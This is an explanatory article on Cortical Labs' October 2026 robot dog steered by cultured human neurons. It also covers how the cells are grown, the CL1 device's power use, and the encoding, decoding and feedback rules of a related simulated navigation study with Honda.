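# The robot dog steered by lab-grown human brain cells

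## What was the robot dog shown in October 2026?

In October 2026 Cortical Labs, a biocomputing company in Melbourne, Australia, showed a four-legged robot steered by living human neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain and nerves. The robot walked to a target on a simple map. The company had grown the neurons in a laboratory, on a chip with electrodes, and software translated their electrical activity into the robot's movements. The first press report seems to have been *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026), published on 20 October. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) followed on 31 October, with pictures and statements from the company.

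Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a device that houses neurons on a chip together with life support and a computer. The company had already shown neurons playing the video games Pong and Doom. The dog extended the same idea from video games to a machine that moves across a floor.

The company made fairly modest claims for the dog. Brett Kagan, its co-founder, told Nield that the robot was "a simple demonstration" that "helps make the opportunity tangible". (Some reports call Kagan the chief executive and others the chief scientist. He held both posts in March 2026, according to *Discussing Actual Intelligence with Dr Brett Kagan and Jenn Leung* (Widdicombe, Kagan and Leung, 2026).) Kagan thinks the approach could eventually support robots that have to make decisions in unpredictable places. Today's robots can walk, run and do acrobatics, but in his view "determining where and when to do actions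 remains a challenge". Nield adds that the technology is not yet very fast or efficient.

### Neurons, cultures and chips

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a pulse of voltage across its outer membrane that lasts about a thousandth of a second. Spikes pass from one neuron to the next through junctions called synapses, which can grow stronger or weaker over time. Neurons in a dish do all of this too, connecting to one another and firing spontaneously.

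The dog's neurons were grown in a laboratory, not taken from a person's brain. Such neurons usually start as adult blood or skin cells, as Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* explains for the company's earlier work. Laboratory staff reprogram these cells into stem cells, which can develop into many other cell types, and then steer them towards becoming neurons. WATTBA's *Gekweekte menselijke zenuwcellen op een chip sturen een robothond naar een doel* (2026), a Dutch report on the dog, describes two kinds of neurons, one belonging to the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the other to the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

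These cells form a thin layer on the chip. A population of living neurons in a dish or on a chip is called a culture. The number of neurons that steered the dog is not public; Nield writes only of a small group. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a related study from the same company, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) put 200,000 neurons on each chip that held both kinds. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, more than 400,000 times as many.

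A flat culture is also different from an organoid, which is a three-dimensional ball of lab-grown tissue, up to a few millimetres wide, that resembles an organ in some ways. Researchers have used organoids of the heart, liver, lung and brain in biomedical work for about 15 years, according to UC Santa Cruz (2026). Even brain organoids are much simpler than brains. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, described the ones in a recent learning experiment as "incredibly minimal neural circuits".

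The culture sits on an electrode array, a grid of tiny contacts that can each deliver a small pulse of current to the cells around it and detect the voltage changes when those cells fire. The chips that Zhou and colleagues used had sixty contacts for up to 200,000 neurons, so an array of this kind records only a sample of the culture's activity.

The last idea a newcomer needs is the closed loop. In an open-loop experiment a researcher stimulates the cells and records what they do, and their response has no effect on what happens next. In a closed loop it does. For a robot, one turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

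1. Software takes some fact about the robot's situation and converts it into electrical pulses. This step is called encoding.
2. The pulses reach the culture through the electrodes, and the neurons respond with spikes.
3. Software converts the recorded spikes into an action, such as a turn. This is decoding.
4. The robot carries out the action, which changes its situation, and the new situation determines the next pulses.

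Cortical Labs also stimulates the cells as feedback after an action, with patterned pulses if the result was good and random pulses if it was bad. According to Nield, feedback loops of electrical signals got the dog to its target, so it ran in some kind of closed loop, but the exact rules are not public.

### Why "powered by" and "brain" mislead

Batteries and motors move the robot dog, and the cultured neurons give it a direction. Coirault (2026), in *Des scientifiques ont connecté des neurones humains à un chien robot*, likewise says the neurons indicate which way the machine should go. Nield's headline describes the dog as "powered by" human brain cells, but the cells supply no power. A spike measured at an electrode is typically some tens of millionths of a volt, too little to turn a motor. Kagan's remarks about "where and when" also describe the neurons as directing the robot rather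 than coordinating its four legs, which conventional software ordinarily does in walking robots.

Adrien (2026), in *Un chien robot guidé par des neurones humains vivants*, says more carefully that the cells take part in choosing the robot's movements. This seems about right, because the robot's route depends both on the cells and on two rules that people wrote, one that turns the robot's situation into pulses and one that turns spikes into a command. Even "choosing" is shorthand. It means that a different pattern of spikes would have produced a different turn, and it implies nothing about whether the culture has any notion of a robot or a target.

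"Brain" is even less accurate. Hi-News.ru's *Выращенный в лаборатории мозг читает Брайль и управляет роботом-собакой* ("Lab-grown brain reads Braille and controls a robot dog," 2026) explains in its opening paragraphs that nobody grew a whole brain and that the word is rather loose. McRae's headline has the same problem. Both also combine two unrelated pieces of work. In the Braille experiment, University of Bristol researchers used organoids to process signals from a robotic finger as it felt raised letters. The dog came from Cortical Labs, and WATTBA describes its cells as loose cells in a thin layer, not a piece of brain tissue.

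### What is public about the dog, and what is not

Very little technical information about the demonstration is available, so basic questions about it have partial answers or none. No announcement, video or paper from Cortical Labs that describes the dog in detail has been found. The company gave reporters pictures and quotations, and it may have published more. But on 22 October, two days after the first report, its home page promoted the CL1, a cloud service and the Pong experiment, and did not mention a dog.

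Nield does not name the robot's manufacturer or model. WATTBA's article includes a picture of a black robot dog in a laboratory, but the site labels it as an AI-generated illustration, so it does not show the real robot.

The reports differ on where the cells were. Nield writes that the team "fitted out" a robotic dog with neurons, which could suggest that the robot carried the chip on its back. According to Coirault, the neurons were alive in a box a few metres away, and the robot itself had neither a brain nor an AI model. Coirault's version is more plausible, since neurons need warmth and nutrients, and Cortical Labs advertises the CL1 as a self-contained unit that keeps them alive for up to six months and that users can connect to cameras and actuators (devices that produce movement). A robot connected to such a unit would only need to receive commands. The box was probably a CL1, but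 this is inferred from Nield's statement that the dog shared a setup with the related simulation, which ran on CL1s.

What the robot sensed is not public, and it matters a good deal for how impressive the result is. "A simple map" could mean that the robot searched for its target with a camera, or that a computer already held the positions of both the robot and the target and passed the cells a cue such as "left" or "right", which would be a far easier task.

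The actions the cells could select are also not public. The simulated agent in the related study could move forward, turn left or turn right. It would be natural to give a real robot the same three options, but nobody has confirmed that Cortical Labs did so.

Nield doesn't say how many runs the team made, how many succeeded, or how long the robot took to reach the target. There is also no public comparison with a robot that turned at random. On a small map, such a robot will sometimes reach the target by luck, so a single successful walk would be weak evidence that the neurons were doing anything useful. A hundred walks, with a count of the failures, would be a better test.

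An earlier demonstration on the company's hardware shows why these gaps matter. In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of neurons playing Doom. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, looked at the notes that Sean Cole, the independent researcher behind the code, had published with it. Cole warned that the decoder in that system "tends to start becoming a policy head", which is the part of an AI program that selects the action. The conventional software that was supposed to read the neurons' output could therefore learn to play the game without them. Cole included modes that let other people test whether the cells mattered. Nothing suggests that the dog's software had the same fault, but outsiders cannot check without published code or a control test.

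### The separate study with Honda

Many of the numbers that press reports give alongside the dog come from a different study by Zhou and colleagues. Cortical Labs carried it out with Honda Research Institute Europe, a research arm of the Japanese carmaker. The task took place entirely in simulation. Cultures on CL1 devices determined the moves of a simulated creature searching for "food" in a small walled grid. The team mainly wanted to find out which ways of stimulating the cells work. Johnson Zhou, a research software engineer at Cortical Labs, told Nield that the challenge lies in "finding reliable ways to communicate with biological systems".

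The two pieces of work compare as follows. A configuration, in the study, is one combination of stimulation and timing settings.

| | Robot dog | Navigation study |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | Cortical Labs | Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe |
| What moved | A physical four-legged robot | A simulated agent on a 6 × 6 grid |
| The goal | A target on a simple map | Food, which moves to a new place once the agent reaches it |
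| Information given to the cells | Not public | Where a simulated smell is strongest: left, ahead, or right or behind |
| Available actions | Not public | Move forward, turn left, turn right |
| Number of cultures | Not public | 26 |
| Amount of testing | Not public | 1,296 configurations, over 4,000 hours |
| Control tests | None public | Several, including chips with no neurons on them |
| Public record | Press reports with company pictures and quotations | A full paper, online since May 2026 |

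When an article mentions 4,000 hours of practice or a win over a conventional AI program, it is describing the simulated agent. Zhou and colleagues found twelve configurations with which the cultures consistently improved at the grid task. Their paper includes no physical robot and mentions robot control only as a long-term possibility. Nield attributes the dog to Cortical Labs alone and describes Honda as a partner in the virtual work.

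Success in the grid simulation may not carry over to a physical robot. In the simulation, the agent turns exactly when the software commands it to, and its sensor reading is always correct. A real robot slips, reacts with a delay and has to estimate its position. A physical demonstration could in principle show that the loop between cells and machine tolerates such errors, but in this case nobody outside the company can tell how many of these problems reached the neurons and how many a conventional computer dealt with first.

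In late October Cortical Labs also presented HIVE, a system of fifteen linked CL1s, which is separate from the dog as well. WATTBA reports that this too involved a simulated figure looking for a goal on a grid, to show that linked machines do better than one.

The Honda study's status at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, is unclear. Nield and WATTBA both report that the team presented it there in 2026, but neither says whether this was at the main conference or at one of the workshops, the smaller meetings attached to it. The paper itself names no conference. Nield also describes the research as not yet peer-reviewed, which would fit a workshop better, because the main conference selects its papers by peer review. NeurIPS normally meets around December, so a statement on 31 October that the work "has been presented" there may just be loose wording for a paper that the organisers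 had accepted.

The dog and the study share a company, a general method and probably a device. Cortical Labs may also have run the robot with one of the twelve successful configurations, or even with cultures from the same batches. The five months between the paper and the dog would have left time for this, but there is no public information on whether the company did either.

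## How are the cells grown and kept alive, and do they save energy?

Cortical Labs has not published how it made the neurons for the robot dog. However, the navigation study's appendix describes how to make the cultures used in that study, and the dog's neurons were probably made in much the same way. Making a culture takes about three months. A machine then has to keep it warm, fed and clean around the clock. That machine uses far more electricity than the cells do, which matters a lot for the claim that living neurons save energy.

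### From stem cells to a working culture

Laboratory staff typically turn a consenting volunteer's blood or skin cells into stem cells by switching on a few genes that are normally active in the early embryo. Stem cells keep dividing, so one donation can supply neurons indefinitely. Zhou and colleagues used two stem cell lines, each a population descended from one original sample.

Older experiments mostly used neurons from embryonic rats and mice. *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), a review by Cortical Labs staff, gives several reasons for switching to human cells: rodent neurons usually last only weeks in a dish, every batch requires killing animals, and their properties differ from those of human neurons.

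In the next stage, differentiation, the laboratory adds chemicals that block the signals that would turn the cells into tissues other than neurons. To make cortical neurons, Zhou and colleagues first blocked signals that prevent stem cells from becoming neural stem cells, the precursors of neurons. They also blocked WNT, a signal that helps set a cell's position along an embryo's head-to-tail axis, and later MEK, part of a pathway that keeps cells dividing. A different protocol produced the three main types of hippocampal neuron.

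In a faster method, the laboratory forces a "master" gene to switch on, and the stem cell skips most of these steps. This tends to produce neurons of almost a single type. Kagan and colleagues doubt that such pure populations behave much like real neural tissue, where several types of cell interact.

The team froze the cortical cells after 30 days and the hippocampal cells after 40, and stored them in liquid nitrogen. This lets staff grow a large batch and thaw some of it whenever a chip is ready. Freezing and thawing kill some cells, so on the day of use staff tested the thawed cells with a blue dye that enters only dead ones, and used a batch only if more than 90 per cent were alive.

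Neurons do not stick well to a bare chip. In the body, a web of proteins holds them in place, and a coating on the chip has to imitate this web, according to *Starting a Synthetic Biological Intelligence Lab from Scratch* (Tanveer, Patel and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial that Cortical Labs staff helped to write. Too little coating lets the cells come loose and weakens their signals, and too much kills them. Zhou and colleagues applied a synthetic polymer first and then laminin, one of the proteins that neurons normally attach to.

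The team then put 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons onto the 60-electrode array in a drop of five millionths of a litre. They waited an hour before adding more liquid, which gave the cells time to attach near the electrodes instead of drifting across the chip.

Some chips also got astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons in the brain, for example by clearing away used signalling chemicals. The team seeded 70,000 of them up to three days before the neurons, so that the neurons landed on a layer of living astrocytes. The neurons were not taken from a brain, but these astrocytes were "primary" cells, which means that they came from human tissue and not from reprogrammed stem cells. In the first stage of the study, the chips without astrocytes had a soft silicone ring around the electrodes.

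The study began with a broad screen of all 1,296 configurations, followed by a closer test of the best ones. The cultures were not the same throughout:

| Part of the study | Cultures | Neurons | Support | Feeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad screen | 7 | Cortical and hippocampal | Silicone ring | By hand, daily |
| Broad screen | 9 | Cortical and hippocampal | Astrocytes | The CL1's own pump |
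| Closer test | 10 | Cortical only | Astrocytes in some | By hand, daily |

WATTBA describes the dog's cells as part cortical and part hippocampal, which fits the broad screen better than the closer test. This may be a hint about what steered the dog, or WATTBA may have taken the detail from the paper.

A week after seeding, the team treated the culture for one day with a drug that stops cells from dividing. Mature neurons don't divide, so the drug mainly affects leftover cells that would otherwise overgrow the culture. From then on, the cells lived in a medium (a nutrient liquid) that supports electrical activity, with antibiotics and a growth factor that helps neurons survive. An incubator kept them at 37°C in air with 5 per cent carbon dioxide, and the carbon dioxide keeps the liquid's acidity stable.

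Staff replaced half of the medium three times a week. Tanveer and colleagues recommend partial changes because a full change would stress the cells and wash away useful substances they release.

The cultures then matured for 60 days before the team tested them. Newly seeded neurons have few working connections, and the navigation task depends on signals spreading from the stimulated part of the culture to other parts. Mouse stem cells can form extensive networks within 25 days, according to Tanveer and colleagues, while human ones take two to three months.

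A culture can also fail. Tanveer and colleagues show photographs of a mouse culture that they seeded without antimicrobial drugs and with too little coating. It looked passable on the first day. By day six microbes were competing with the neurons for nutrients, and by day 14 only dead cells remained.

The company grows the neurons in a thin layer rather than in thicker tissue, which would hold more of them, partly because a culture has no blood vessels. Nutrients have to seep in from the liquid and reach only about 0.3 millimetres deep, so cells further inside would starve.

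### Does a chip hold 200,000 neurons or 800,000?

Scientific American reported in a single article that 200,000 neurons played Doom and that each of the company's units "can house about 800,000". The 800,000 figure seems to be the device's capacity, and 200,000 the number of neurons the company usually puts in. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, also reported around 200,000 cells in each unit at the company's Melbourne site.

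According to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*, each CL1 contains about 800,000 neurons. This could be a misreading of the capacity, or it could reflect an earlier practice, since the company's older Pong experiment used about a million cells per array, according to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of that work.

Even 200,000 is only the number of neurons seeded. Some die within the first day, and nobody has published a count of those still alive when testing began. In the closer test, the team also left out the hippocampal neurons. Unless they added extra cortical neurons to compensate, each of the ten cultures started with about 100,000.

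### What the CL1 does, and what it costs

The CL1 does the work of an incubator and, at least in principle, of the person who feeds the cells. In Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*, Kagan says its life-support system filters out waste, controls the temperature, mixes gases and pumps the liquid around. D+I, which helped engineer the device, says in *Cortical Labs* that it works on a desk or in a rack.

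Kagan and colleagues argue that long experiments need automatic feeding, because it saves labour and gives the cells steadier conditions. However, only nine of the 26 cultures in the navigation study relied on the pump. For the other 17, the CL1 served as a small incubator and a person changed the liquid every day. Those 17 include all ten cultures in the closer test, which produced the study's main learning results.

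A CL1 costs $35,000 to buy or, according to TechRadar, $300 a week to rent remotely. At that rate, buying becomes cheaper after a little over two years, not counting the cost of fresh cultures. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* reports that the Swiss company FinalSpark rents out access to organoids for $1,000 a month.

Cortical Labs advertises a limit of six months for its cultures on its product page, *Introducing the CL1*. But Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive at the time, told Information Age in March 2026 that the company had kept cells alive for 500 days. Chong also said that staff have to replace the tubing every five or six months, so the advertised limit may have more to do with how long the tubing lasts than with how long the neurons can live.

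Even while a culture survives, its activity changes with age, and Tanveer and colleagues warn that it eventually goes quiet without further treatment. No one knows how to copy what one culture has learned into another, so a dead culture's replacement has to learn from scratch, whereas a robot's broken computer can be replaced with a new one running the same program.

Most users will never handle the cells. Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud* describes a service in which customers write ordinary Python code in a web browser and run it on a remote CL1. Zhou and colleagues also worked this way, using a central server to send configurations to many CL1s and collect the scores.

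The machines behind the service are in Melbourne, where the company opened a site with 120 CL1s in March 2026. Together they would hold about 24 million neurons, roughly a third as many as a mouse's brain, but divided among 120 separate cultures.

A second site is planned for Singapore with the data centre operator DayOne. It is to have as many as 1,000 units, beginning with 20 at the National University of Singapore's medical school, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*. Chong hoped in March that the larger site would start to take shape around September. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) calls the Melbourne and Singapore sites small and says the technology is "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream chips.

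### How much power does a CL1 use?

Cortical Labs advertises the CL1 as "Low power, to the extreme", and in March it described biocomputing to the Australian government as "a practical alternative to energy-intensive AI expansion". Reports differ on how much power one unit uses. Live Science put it at "just a few watts", heise online's *CL1 is the first commercial computer with human brain cells* at 20 watts, and Chong at 30. Neowin's *This is an actual "living" computer, sort of* gives 850 to 1,000 watts for a rack of 30, or about 28 to 33 watts per unit.

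Zhou and colleagues measured the power drawn by 67 CL1s over two days of typical use. The median of their 96,186 readings was 22.7 watts, and 90 per cent fell between 17.5 and 25.2 watts. So "a few watts" is too low and 30 watts is somewhat too high, at least for those two days.

Tom's Hardware made a bolder claim in a headline, that the device "reportedly uses less energy than a calculator". A CL1 draws 22.7 watts, at least 20,000 times as much as a solar pocket calculator, which runs on less than a thousandth of a watt. The claim may come from an estimate for the cells alone, and it would be roughly right for them. If a cultured neuron uses about as much energy as one in the brain, 200,000 of them need only 20 to 50 millionths of a watt, and practically all of the 22.7 watts would go to the equipment around them.

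### Why the comparison with a workstation is unfair

Zhou and colleagues mention that a typical workstation with a graphics processor draws 579 to 641 watts. That is about 26 to 28 times as much as a CL1, which can easily give the impression that the neurons did the same job with a small fraction of the power.

The conventional program in the study needs no such workstation. It was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns by trial and reward, using a small artificial neural network to estimate the value of each action. The network had a single hidden layer of eight units. If its only input was the smell reading, it had 43 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in large AI models, and choosing a move took a few dozen multiplications. A microcontroller that costs a few dollars and draws well under a watt could run the DQN, and the computer inside the CL1 almost certainly could too.

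Energy is power multiplied by time, so comparing watts also ignores how slow the cultures were. In the twelve successful configurations, each step took six or twelve seconds, including the feedback stimulation. At 22.7 watts, that is 136 to 272 joules per step. If the DQN did run on the 641-watt workstation and took a hundredth of a second per step, a generous allowance for so small a program, it would use about 6 joules per step. Even on hardware far more powerful than it needs, the conventional program would probably use less energy per step.

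This gap is smaller in a real robot, because its computer has to stay on while the robot walks. But the microcontroller would then be the sensible choice, and the CL1 would still use more energy.

The 22.7 watts also exclude the energy used for the two months in an incubator, the frozen storage and the production of the medium, just as the workstation's figure excludes the making of its chips. A culture needs warmth and food even between experiments, when a computer can be switched off. Over six months, one CL1 at the median power draw uses about 100 kilowatt-hours, whether or not anyone uses it.

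Zhou and colleagues decline to give an efficiency figure, and they explain why. Engineers often rate computers by the number of arithmetic operations they perform per second for each watt. Neurons do not perform arithmetic in that sense, because they work through continuous and partly random chemical processes. Neuroscientists also do not yet know exactly how neurons compute, so nobody can say how many operations a culture's activity is equivalent to. The team expects fair benchmarks to become possible as neuroscientists learn more.

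This is a good reason not to count operations, but other comparisons are possible. One could train the cultures and the DQN on the same grid task until they reach the same score, and measure the electricity each used on suitable hardware. This would not require knowing how neurons compute. The study already has the task and the scores, so the test should be feasible now, and the DQN would very likely use less electricity for this task.

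### Why the brain's 20 watts don't carry over

Much of the optimism about energy savings is based on the human brain, which runs on an estimated 10 to 20 watts. Feng Guo, a bioengineer at Indiana University Bloomington, told Scientific American that silicon computers would need at least a million times more energy for similar computing power. Even if this is right, the comparison applies to a whole brain, whose 86 billion neurons have an elaborate structure shaped by evolution and years of experience, while the connections in a culture are mostly unplanned.

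The brain's 20 watts also leave out the rest of the body. A resting person uses around 100 watts in total, some of which powers the heart, lungs and other organs that keep the brain supplied and warm. A CL1 does the same work with pumps and heaters for a tiny number of cells. If every 200,000 neurons needed their own CL1, running as many neurons as a human brain has would take almost ten megawatts.

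Steering a robot with a cell culture also takes energy to convert signals from the cells to the electronics and back. In some sensing systems, converting signals into digital form and processing them can use most of the energy, according to *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computing with unconventional materials. The survey includes living tissue and finds that no single material is best on every measure.

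The ten-megawatt figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, because support equipment does not have to grow in proportion to the number of neurons. If a CL1 really can house 800,000 neurons, four times today's number, it could probably keep them alive for little more electricity. It is unknown whether they would be four times as useful. Daniel Tanneberg of Honda Research Institute Europe, one of the lead researchers on the navigation study, told Nield there is "great potential" in energy efficiency that researchers "can now begin to explore and evaluate", which is a fair summary of the current position.

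Steering a robot dog with brain cells could save only a little energy. Walking robots of this type typically draw a hundred watts or more, mostly for their motors, which would need the same power whatever steered the robot.

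## How does the activity of cells become a movement?

In the navigation study, software turns a sensor reading into pulses, counts the spikes that follow, and moves a simulated agent according to which part of the culture became most active. Zhou and colleagues describe these rules in enough detail for a reader to follow a single step from start to finish, which is not possible for the robot dog. Unlike the simulated agent, a physical dog also needs a program that keeps it on its feet.

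### The loop in one line

Zhou and colleagues write the path from sensor to action as three functions, one inside another:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Read from the inside out, the formula starts with the sensor reading, x. The encoder, e, turns it into a pattern of pulses. The letter b stands for biology, meaning whatever the culture does in response to those pulses. The decoder, d, turns the resulting spikes into an action, y.

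The encoder, the decoder and the rule that selects the feedback stimulation stay the same for a whole trial, so only b can change. Feedback and the culture's own earlier activity can change it, and it can also drift without any stimulation because living neurons keep adjusting their connections. It is also noisy, so the same pulses may lead to a different action a minute later.

The team kept the software fixed so that any improvement in the agent during a trial would have to come from the cells or from chance, not from learning in the encoder or decoder. The Doom system did not have this safeguard, because its decoder could learn.

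The encoder's settings stayed fixed within a trial, but the team changed them between trials. The 1,296 configurations are every combination of four minimum and four maximum pulse frequencies, and three values each for pulse strength, pulse width and two timing settings (4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296).

### What the agent senses

The food gives off a simulated smell that fades exponentially with distance. The sensor outputs one of three numbers: −1 if the smell is strongest to the agent's left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and +1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. The output does not include the strength of the smell or the distance to the food.

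"Right" and "behind" can have the same number because turning right works for both. If the food is directly behind, the agent turns right, which puts the food on its right. The reading is still +1, so it turns right again and faces the food.

The team deliberately kept the input this simple because a camera image would have raised the separate problem of how to represent a complicated scene in pulses. An ordinary program could choose the right action every time with three lines of code, one for each reading. The culture starts without any such rules, and the electrodes do not supply them.

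### From a number to pulses

The encoder expresses the reading as a frequency, in hertz (Hz), or pulses per second. Each configuration has a minimum frequency and a maximum frequency, and the encoder places the reading between them in proportion:

F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

The lowest reading is −1 and the highest is +1, so the fraction at the end is 0 for left, one half for ahead, and 1 for right or behind. With a range of 4 to 40 Hz, a reading of 0 gives 4 + 36 × ½ = 22 Hz. All twelve successful configurations used one of three ranges:

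| Sensor reading | Smell is strongest | Correct action | 4–40 Hz range | 4–60 Hz range | 4–80 Hz range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Left | Turn left | 4 Hz | 4 Hz | 4 Hz |
| 0 | Ahead | Move forward | 22 Hz | 32 Hz | 42 Hz |
| +1 | Right or behind | Turn right | 40 Hz | 60 Hz | 80 Hz |

In each pulse of the successful configurations, a current of 2.5 millionths of an ampere flows one way for 40 or 80 millionths of a second, and then an equal current flows back. The two halves cancel out, so no charge builds up on the electrode.

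All the electrodes in the encoding region deliver the same pulses at the same moment, so only the frequency of the pulses carries information about where the food is. The decoder, however, uses only the location of the cells' activity, because it compares three separate regions of the chip. The culture therefore has to convert differences in pulse frequency into differences in where the cells are active, and Zhou and colleagues consider this conversion the task the cells have to learn.

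The position of the electrodes matters a lot for this. In the broad screen, the encoding region was on one side of the chip and the decoding regions were on the other. The team found this limiting because neurons do not cover a chip evenly. For the closer test, they put the encoding region in the middle, at an equal distance from all three decoding regions. Activity that simply spread outwards would then reach all three about equally. A real culture may still favour one region because of how its connections grew, but a constant preference would produce the same action whatever the sensor reading, so it would not help the robot find food.

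### From spikes to an action

While the pulses arrive, the CL1 monitors the voltage at its electrodes and detects the spikes. The decoder then counts the spikes in each of three regions, one for turning left, one for moving forward and one for turning right.

Some regions are always busier than others, so the decoder compares each region's count with that region's spontaneous activity, measured over a period as long as 60 interactions just before the episode. The region with the highest activity relative to its own baseline determines the action.

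Suppose the food is to the agent's left and the encoder uses the 4–40 Hz range. The reading is −1, so the encoding electrodes deliver 4 pulses a second. If stimulation lasts four seconds, each of them delivers 16 pulses. The spike counts below are invented, and dividing by the baseline is the simplest way to make the comparison:

| Region | Normal count in four seconds | Count in this step | Count divided by normal |
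|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 50 | 70 | 1.40 |
| Move forward | 80 | 88 | 1.10 |
| Turn right | 40 | 42 | 1.05 |

The forward region produced the most spikes, but the left region's activity rose the most above its normal level, so the agent turned left. If the movement had been chosen by raw spike counts, the agent would have moved forward and probably continued until it hit a wall.

Comparing the regions also prevents the cells from signaling "right" just by firing more overall. Forty pulses a second may well excite the whole culture more than four do, but if all three regions become twice as active, their order stays the same and so does the action.

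This decoder discards the order and exact timing of the spikes, although neurons may well carry information in both. The team chose a simple decoder so that differences between configurations would reflect the encoding settings. A more complex decoder might extract more information from the same culture, but it would also make it harder to tell how much of the processing the cells had done.

### Reward and feedback

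After each action, the software calculates a reward. The reward is +2 for reaching the food and −0.2 for hitting a wall. Otherwise, it is the relative change in the strength of the smell, so it is positive if the agent has moved closer to the food and negative if it has moved away.

The size of the reward counts towards the agent's score, but the cells get no information about it. The feedback rule uses only whether the reward is above zero:

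- **Above zero:** the electrodes deliver five short bursts, spread across the feedback period. Each burst lasts 80 thousandths of a second at 100 Hz, which makes about eight pulses.
- **Zero or below:** the electrodes deliver random pulses. Each electrode has a one in three chance of being active, and the gaps between pulses vary between about 40 and 333 thousandths of a second (3 to 25 Hz).

Both kinds of feedback go to the encoding region and the decoding regions, using pulses of the same strength and width as the encoding. The team intends the patterned bursts to reinforce the activity that led to a good action, and the random pulses to push the culture towards trying something else. The two also differ in how long they stimulate the culture. The five bursts add up to only 0.4 seconds, so after a good action the culture gets no pulses for most of the feedback period.

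The culture receives the same bursts whether the reward is +2 for food or a tiny amount for moving one square closer. The feedback at each step therefore distinguishes only between good and bad moves.

These rules seem to penalize correct turns. The strength of the smell depends on the distance to the food, which doesn't change when the agent turns on the spot. If the reward is therefore zero, the correct left turn in the example above leads to random pulses, just as hitting a wall does. Conversely, if the food is two squares to the left and one square ahead, the sensor indicates a left turn, but moving forward would earn the patterned bursts because it brings the agent closer.

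So the feedback does not always reward the correct action for the sensor reading. This may help explain why any improvement in the cultures came mainly from moving forward at better moments. A correct turn would be rewarded only indirectly, on the next step. The food is then ahead, so the reading is 0 and the electrodes deliver 22 pulses a second. If the forward region responds most strongly, the agent moves closer and the patterned bursts follow.

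### Why one move takes six or twelve seconds

The study measures time in ticks. The successful configurations ran at one or two ticks per second and used four ticks for each step, so the stimulation that carries the sensor reading lasted four or two seconds. Feedback always lasts twice as long as that:

| Ticks per second | Stimulation and counting | Feedback | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 seconds | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
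| 2 | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |

The agent needs ten forward moves and at least one turn to cross the grid from one corner to the opposite one. Without mistakes, this takes 66 seconds at the faster setting and 132 at the slower one. A run of 150 steps takes 15 or 30 minutes.

The neurons themselves respond faster than this. WATTBA mentions an earlier robot dog, at the University of California San Diego, that turned away from an obstacle within 50 milliseconds of a signal to a brain organoid. In the navigation study, feedback takes up most of the time, and collecting enough spikes to compare takes up the rest.

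The team also tried faster settings. The fastest in the broad screen, with four ticks per second and two ticks per step, would complete a step in 1.5 seconds, and the slowest would take 24. Steps with fewer ticks tended to do better in that screen, but all twelve configurations that passed the closer test used four ticks, though the team had also tested two. One possible reason is that very short steps contain too few pulses, since half a second at 4 Hz has only two.

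These delays are serious for a robot moving through a real room. At half a metre per second, a slow walk, it would cover three metres in a six-second step and six metres in a 12-second one. Its reactions could take longer than one step. If a person walks in front of the robot just after a sensor reading, the cells receive no signal about the person until the next reading, and the new action comes only after another round of stimulation. The robot could therefore take up to eight seconds to react at the faster setting and up to 16 at the slower one.

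A robot with these timings could make one short move and then stand still until the next command. This would work on a simple map with a stationary target. In a busy place, a conventional program would have to detect obstacles and stop the robot when necessary.

Leaving out the feedback once a culture had learned the task would cut each step to two or four seconds. But Zhou and colleagues used feedback in all their experiments, so it is unclear how long the cells would keep behaving the same way without it.

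### What keeps a robot dog on its feet?

A four-legged robot would fall over if its legs had to wait six seconds for instructions. Engineers therefore usually separate walking from choosing a direction. A robot from the University of Leeds and University College London is a well-documented example. It contains no living cells and has nothing to do with Cortical Labs. Humphreys and Zhou (2024), in *Learning to Adapt through Bio-Inspired Gait Strategies for Versatile Quadruped Locomotion*, describe how they trained a Unitree A1, a dog-sized robot with 12 joints. (This is Chengxu Zhou of University College London, not Johnson Zhou of Cortical Labs.)

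The robot receives a command that consists of three speeds: forwards, sideways and turning. Software then does the rest at three different rates:

1. A hundred times a second, one artificial neural network selects a gait, which is a pattern of leg movements such as a trot, a run or a hop.
2. Five hundred times a second, a second network sets a target angle for each of the 12 joints. It takes into account the body's tilt and speed, the current joint angles, and which feet are on the ground.
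3. A thousand times a second, a short formula works out how hard each motor has to push to reach its target.

These programs have no information about where the robot is supposed to go, and they do not use a camera. Both networks learned entirely in simulation, one in six hours and the other in nine, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. For the outdoor tests, the team directed the robot with a programmed route or a joystick, according to the University of Leeds' *Animal-inspired AI robot learns to navigate unfamiliar terrain*.

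The walking software can deal with quite serious trouble without help from the person holding the joystick. On a pile of loose timber, one of the robot's back feet slipped on a plank and hit another one. The first network switched to bounding and to pronking (jumping with all four legs at once) until the robot was stable again.

In a robot dog steered by a culture, the cells would replace the joystick. "Forward" could become a command to walk one metre, at half a metre per second for two seconds. "Left" could become a command to make about a quarter turn, at one radian (about 57 degrees) per second for 1.6 seconds. People would have to write this translation too. If the robot used the Leeds software, the second network would update the joints 3,000 times during one six-second step.

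Walking is much harder than the grid task, and conventional software handles the walking. The dimensions of the Leeds robot's second network imply about 200,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the conventional program that learned the grid task may have had only 43. These counts are a crude measure of difficulty, but the gap is very large.

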